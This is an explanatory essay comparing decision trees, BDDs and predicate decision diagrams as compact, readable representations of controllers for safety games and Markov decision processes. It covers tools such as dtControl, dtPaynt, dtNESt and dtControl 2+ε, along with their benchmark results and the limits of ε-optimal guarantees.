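In 2019, Ashok and colleagues thought that merging a tree's repeated branches "would not save much", because a tree uses different tests in different branches and identical subtrees are rare. Křetínský, Christoph Weinhuber (a co-author of dtControl 2.0) and three other colleagues tested this in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff et al., 2025), which combines the readable tests of a tree with the shared branches of a BDD.

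Their method starts from an exact tree with axis-aligned tests and treats each test as a yes/no variable. It then builds a BDD over these variables, which merges identical parts but forces the tests into the same order on every path. For the ten-room controller with all its allowed actions, this reduces 8,648 decision nodes to 1,332. Searching for a better order reduces this to 419. The program then removes contradictory paths, such as one on which a temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20, leaving 344 nodes. A last step uses the states outside the table, for which any answer is acceptable, but it removes no more nodes here.

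Across 25 controllers, the predicate decision diagrams had on average 77% fewer decision nodes than ordinary BDDs, which test single bits, while the trees had 73% fewer. The diagrams had on average 16% fewer decision nodes than the trees. All these averages are geometric means.

Two controllers account for nearly all of that 16%. The ten-room diagram is 25 times smaller than the tree, and the traffic diagram has 2,350 nodes compared with the tree's 6,286. The diagram was smaller than the tree for 8 controllers, the same size for 8 and larger for 9. The 2019 guess was therefore about right for most controllers but badly wrong for a few large, repetitive ones. Counting the leaves would make the diagrams compare better, because a diagram needs only one leaf for each different set of actions, while the ten-room tree repeats the same sets over 8,649 leaves.

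Chakraborty and colleagues did not determinize any controller. This matters for the ten-room controller, because dropping actions leaves a tree of 7 nodes, where a diagram would have almost nothing to share. Diagrams are also slightly harder to export, since nested if-else statements cannot share a branch and a programmer would have to add jumps or separate functions.

The 2020 paper's abstract describes decision trees as smaller than BDDs, without qualification. In the paper's own results for exact trees with axis-aligned tests, the tree is smaller for five controllers, counting two for which the BDD was never finished, and the BDD is smaller for the other five. The largest reductions come mostly from determinization. Trees work very well for a safety controller that can give up most of its allowed actions. If a second program needs those actions to save fuel or improve comfort, it is worth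 also building a predicate decision diagram and keeping whichever is smaller.

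## Near-optimal trees for probabilistic models

Safety controllers usually leave dtControl plenty of actions to drop. Controllers for Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which chance decides what follows each action, leave it none, because the model checker Storm exports a single optimal action for each state. For the 2021 paper, Ashok and colleagues converted 19 such controllers and compared each tree with a BDD and with the plain list of states. The tree was the smallest of the three for 14 controllers, the BDD for 3 and the list for 2. (The paper's text credits trees with only 13, but 13, 3 and 2 add up to 18, and its table shows 14.)

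Some of the savings were large. One controller with 104,892 states became a tree of 1,543 nodes, while the BDD had 43,165. But a tree of that size is still too large to read, and eight of the 19 trees had more than 700 nodes. The worst case was pnueli-zuck.5, a model of five processes that compete for a shared resource. Its 303,427 states produced a tree of 150,341 nodes, three times as many as the BDD's 50,128.

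Ashok and colleagues suspected that the trees would shrink if Storm exported several actions per state. They also suggested that a later version could replace the controller with a simpler one that is still ε-optimal, meaning that its value is within ε of the best possible. Researchers have since followed up both ideas.

### Copying a controller or finding a better one

dtControl takes one fixed controller and looks for a small tree that represents it. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, object that this is the wrong starting point. An MDP can have many optimal controllers, and Storm returns just one of them. Another may fit into a far smaller tree, and a slightly worse one into a smaller tree still. In their experiments, they found optimal controllers that needed only two levels of tests where Storm's own controller did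 not fit into five.

Their example is a robot in a slippery maze, where each move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The best controller needs 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and any tree that represents it has at least four levels of tests. A tree with two levels needs 13.3 steps on average. It steers the robot away from a staircase of walls in one corner and performs badly only in that corner. In one cell it sends the robot into a wall, so the robot stays in that cell until it happens to slip out.

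Their tool, dtPaynt, searches for the best tree up to a given depth. It starts with a family of trees, such as all those with at most two levels of tests. For each state, it works out which actions at least one tree in the family could choose, then uses Storm to compute the best controller that takes only those actions. No tree in the family can do better than this controller, so if its value doesn't beat the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the family. Otherwise, a constraint solver checks whether some tree in the family represents the controller. If so, dtPaynt records that tree as the new best. If not, it splits the family in two, using the solver's conflict to decide where to split, and repeats the procedure on each half.

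The trees also follow the convention that when a leaf names an action that isn't available in the current state, the controller picks an available action at random. This makes the trees smaller because they don't have to record which actions are available in each state.

For a protocol in which processes agree on a value by tossing coins ("consensus"), dtPaynt found a tree with 10 decision nodes, about 38 times smaller than dtControl's. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as achieving 93% of the optimal performance, on a scale where acting at random scores 0% and the best controller scores 100%. On a model of inventory management, dtPaynt's tree was 16 times smaller than dtControl's with no loss in performance.

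dtPaynt is much slower, however. It usually ran until the 20-minute limit, while dtControl needed less than 2 seconds for each of these models. dtPaynt also does poorly when a good tree has to be deep. For one maze it found a tree 25 times smaller than dtControl's, but with a score of only 0.76.

The number of states matters less. dtPaynt can handle a million states if a small tree is good enough, and in 103 seconds it found an optimal tree for pnueli-zuck.5 that contains no tests. For the same model, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran dtControl after removing every state that the controller never reaches and every state with only one available action, which left only 2,395 states. dtControl's tree still had 1,258 decision nodes, but it was far smaller than the one from 2021. Much of the size of dtControl's earlier tree evidently came from learning unnecessary decisions.

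### Shrinking a large tree piece by piece

dtPaynt can also start from a tree that dtControl has built. It picks a subtree, keeps everything else fixed and searches for a smaller replacement. This search is much easier because it involves only the states that reach the subtree.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried this on "csma", a model of stations that share a communication line, in a version with 1.5 million states. dtPaynt alone had found no good small tree for it. dtControl's tree had 236 decision nodes in 19 levels. In 30 minutes, dtPaynt examined 34 subtrees and replaced 24 of them. The resulting tree had 22 decision nodes in 6 levels and lost less than 1% of the performance. The tree for a larger consensus model was harder to shrink. After an hour and 37 replacements, it had gone from 841 decision nodes to 452.

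Křetínský and Chakraborty then joined the dtPaynt team to turn this into a separate tool, dtNESt. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) presented it a few months later. dtControl builds a tree from an optimal controller, dtPaynt shrinks its subtrees, and both programs then process the result in further rounds. The paper reports far smaller trees, for models much larger than optimal tree learners can handle.

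A local search can still get stuck far from the smallest tree. The model "ij.10" describes ten processes in a ring that pass tokens around until only one token is left. dtControl's tree for it has 1,317 nodes and dtNESt's has 719, although a single node is enough.

### From 33 nodes to 5

That single-node tree comes from the newest member of the family. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, connected dtControl directly to Storm, so that the program can use the model as well as the finished table. The user supplies the model, a goal and a tolerance ε. The program must return a tree T with

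|V^T(s₀) − V(s₀)| ≤ ε,

where s₀ is the initial state, V(s₀) is the best value any controller can achieve from there, and V^T(s₀) is the value the tree achieves. For a reachability goal, the value is the probability of reaching it.

The worked example is a robot on a hillside that must cross a small grid to a place that needs repair without hitting an obstacle. It can move in four directions, but each move carries a 10% chance of sliding south. As in earlier work, Storm first builds the model and computes the best possible value and one optimal controller. Then dtControl 2 turns this controller into a tree of 33 nodes.

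The new program then discards states that don't matter. For instance, a robot acting optimally never enters the column x = 0, so the tree needs no decisions there. Such reductions shrink the tree to 21 nodes without any loss of value.

With ε = 0.001, the tree shrinks to 5 nodes (two tests and three leaves). The robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. This is slightly suboptimal, because in some places the robot should move right first to avoid the risk of sliding back down into an obstacle. Such slides are rare, though, and most people could remember the rule after reading it once.

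### Why the program can't simply allow every optimal action

Before it removes any states, the program tries to give each state more than one allowed action, since dtControl's determinization works best with a permissive table. An obvious way is to allow every action a whose value is optimal, where the value is

V(s, a) = Σ δ(s, a, s′) · V(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and δ(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′. The formula gives the value of taking action a once and acting optimally from then on. This works for safety goals.

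For reachability, the controller may again never make progress. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, each with one door to the goal and one to the other room. The robot can reach the goal with probability 1 from either room, so all four doors have the optimal value of 1. But if determinization keeps only the door to the other room in both rooms, the robot walks back and forth forever.

Kinská and colleagues therefore add a condition. For each state, the program computes the smallest number of steps in which optimal actions could lead to the goal. It allows an optimal action only if it could lead to a state with a smaller number. In the example, only the two doors to the goal remain. Kinská and colleagues prove that every controller that follows such a table is optimal.

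The program restores some freedom with a second rule, which also allows "choose at random" in states where all actions have the same value. A robot that tosses a coin in each room will reach the goal with probability 1, so a tree with the single leaf "choose at random" is optimal here.

### Leaving out the states that don't matter

The program removes a state from the table if any of four conditions holds:

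- The table allows every available action there.
- No controller that follows the table can reach the state from the initial state.
- Every choice leads to the same later state anyway.
- The best and the worst possible behaviour from that state onwards differ by at most ε in value.

Only the last of these can cause any loss, and the loss doesn't add up over many removed states because the bound covers everything that happens after the system first enters a removed state, including visits to other removed states.

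On average, these rules leave less than 1% of a model's states. Most of the reduction comes from choices that make no difference, since raising ε from 0 to 0.01 hardly changes the number of states removed. For pnueli-zuck.5, which has 307,523 states, starting from a permissive table instead of Storm's own controller reduces the remaining states from 2,395 to 4 and the tree from 1,319 nodes to one.

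### Learning, pruning and checking

The program builds the tree with dtControl's usual procedure but adds some candidate predicates. Each transition in a PRISM-language model has a condition that specifies when it can happen, and the program tries these conditions as predicates. This gives it some of the domain knowledge that experts had to type in for version 2.0. When it scores a predicate, it can also give more weight to important states, such as those the system visits often or those where a mistake has serious consequences.

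It may also stop splitting early and choose the action for a mixed leaf by a vote among its states. dtControl had always avoided such votes as unsafe, but here Storm computes the value of the finished tree. If the value is more than ε from the optimum, the program makes the stopping rule stricter and builds the tree again. After at most six attempts, it goes back to a tree consistent with the whole table.

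Pruning works in a similar way. For each decision node with two leaves below it, the program replaces the node with a single leaf and has Storm compute the value of the resulting tree. It keeps the replacement that worsens the value least and repeats until any further cut would exceed the tolerance ε. Because each cut takes many runs of the model checker, the program prunes only trees with fewer than 50 nodes. With the fully permissive tables, pruning made the trees 30% smaller on average at ε = 0 and 58% smaller at ε = 0.01.

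Because of the final check, the guarantee doesn't depend on the learning heuristics. The 2015 method for building small trees was also meant to produce ε-optimal ones, but Kinská and colleagues reimplemented it and found that it sometimes didn't. A mistake in the new program's learning code could make a tree needlessly large, but Storm would still reject a tree that performed too badly in the model.

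### Thirty-eight models

Kinská and colleagues tested the program on 38 benchmarks, most of them with tens or hundreds of thousands of states. They consider a tree small enough to explain if it has at most 15 nodes, and therefore at most seven tests. The program produced 15 such trees at ε = 0, 28 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 30 at ε = 10⁻². Of those 30, 18 had a single node.

Rounding errors may explain part of the jump from 15 to 28 when a millionth of imprecision is allowed. At ε = 0, the program failed on ten benchmarks because these errors had made Storm's supposedly optimal controllers slightly suboptimal.

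The new program's trees were always smaller than dtControl 2's, and for 12 benchmarks they were more than a hundred times smaller. dtPaynt solved only 15 of the 38 benchmarks. dtNESt was the strongest competitor, but its trees were at least twice as large for 23 benchmarks and more than ten times as large for 10. These figures somewhat overstate the new program's advantage, because they use the smallest tree from 12 configurations and because dtControl 2 had to learn a decision for every state in Storm's export. A more practical selection of three configurations, given the same 20 minutes as dtNESt, still produced smaller trees with few exceptions.

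Three case studies show the range of results, in total nodes:

| Model | dtControl 2 | dtNESt | dtControl 2+ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| csma, two stations, shortest time | 125 | 25 | 5 |
| ij.10 | 1,317 | 719 | 1 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 171,373 | not finished | 1 |

Other models still need large trees. For the consensus protocol, when the goal is to minimize the expected number of steps, the best tree still has 435 nodes at ε = 10⁻². One reason may be that the tolerance is an absolute difference, so the same ε that allows a loss of one percentage point in a probability allows only a hundredth of a step here.

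### What a single node explains

The csma tree is a good explanation in the ordinary sense. If the first station is starting or transmitting, the controller lets it finish, unless there is a collision, in which case it triggers collision detection. If the first station is waiting or done, the controller lets the second one finish. An engineer could compare this rule with what the protocol is supposed to do.

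In ij.10, the tokens merge into one with probability 1 whichever process moves next, so every schedule is optimal and the tree needs only a single node. An engineer can see this property of the protocol from the single-node tree but not from one with 1,317 nodes. The smaller tree explains the model and the goal, but it doesn't show what the system will do.

The leaf for pnueli-zuck.5 specifies an action, which moves the first process out of its starting phase. Whenever that action is unavailable, the controller chooses at random, and the tree doesn't show when this happens. Anyone who wants to predict the next step also needs the model's list of available actions, and the device that runs the tree needs both that list and a source of random numbers. Kinská and colleagues consider this a natural assumption, and users can switch off the heuristics that rely on it. But the comparison of 171,373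 nodes with 1 is not quite fair, because the large tree specifies an available action in every state.

Random choices can also be poor in ways that the goal doesn't measure. The goal for pnueli-zuck.5 is that the first process reaches a certain point, however long it takes. If an engineer also cares about speed, the goal has to include it, and the tree may then need more than one node.

Some single-node trees may be even less informative, because if the best possible probability of reaching the goal is below ε, every controller is ε-optimal and the program's pruning step returns a trivial tree. An absolute tolerance is also risky when accidents are rare. If the best controller crashes once in a million runs, a tree that crashes once in 200 runs is still within ε = 0.01 of it.

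Controllers are also harder to explain when the goal requires memory. dtControl 2+ε is the only one of these tools that supports such goals in general. It adds the memory state as another variable, but Storm numbers the memory states arbitrarily, so the tree may contain a test like "automaton state ≤ 2". Kinská and colleagues call the readability of these trees "somewhat questionable".

### A guarantee from one starting point

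An ε-optimal tree guarantees a value only from the model's initial state, whereas an exact tree is as good as the table from every state in the table. The hillside robot's tree, for example, was built without regard to the column x = 0. If someone puts the robot there, or an unmodeled gust of wind blows it there, the tree still returns an action, but it may not be a good one.

The guarantee is also an average over all runs from the initial state. With ε = 0.001, a tree may fail every time in a state that the system enters once in a thousand runs. This may be acceptable for a scheduling protocol that always starts the same way. For a machine that people switch on in many different situations, an engineer would have to check the tree from each of them, which Storm can do if the model includes them.
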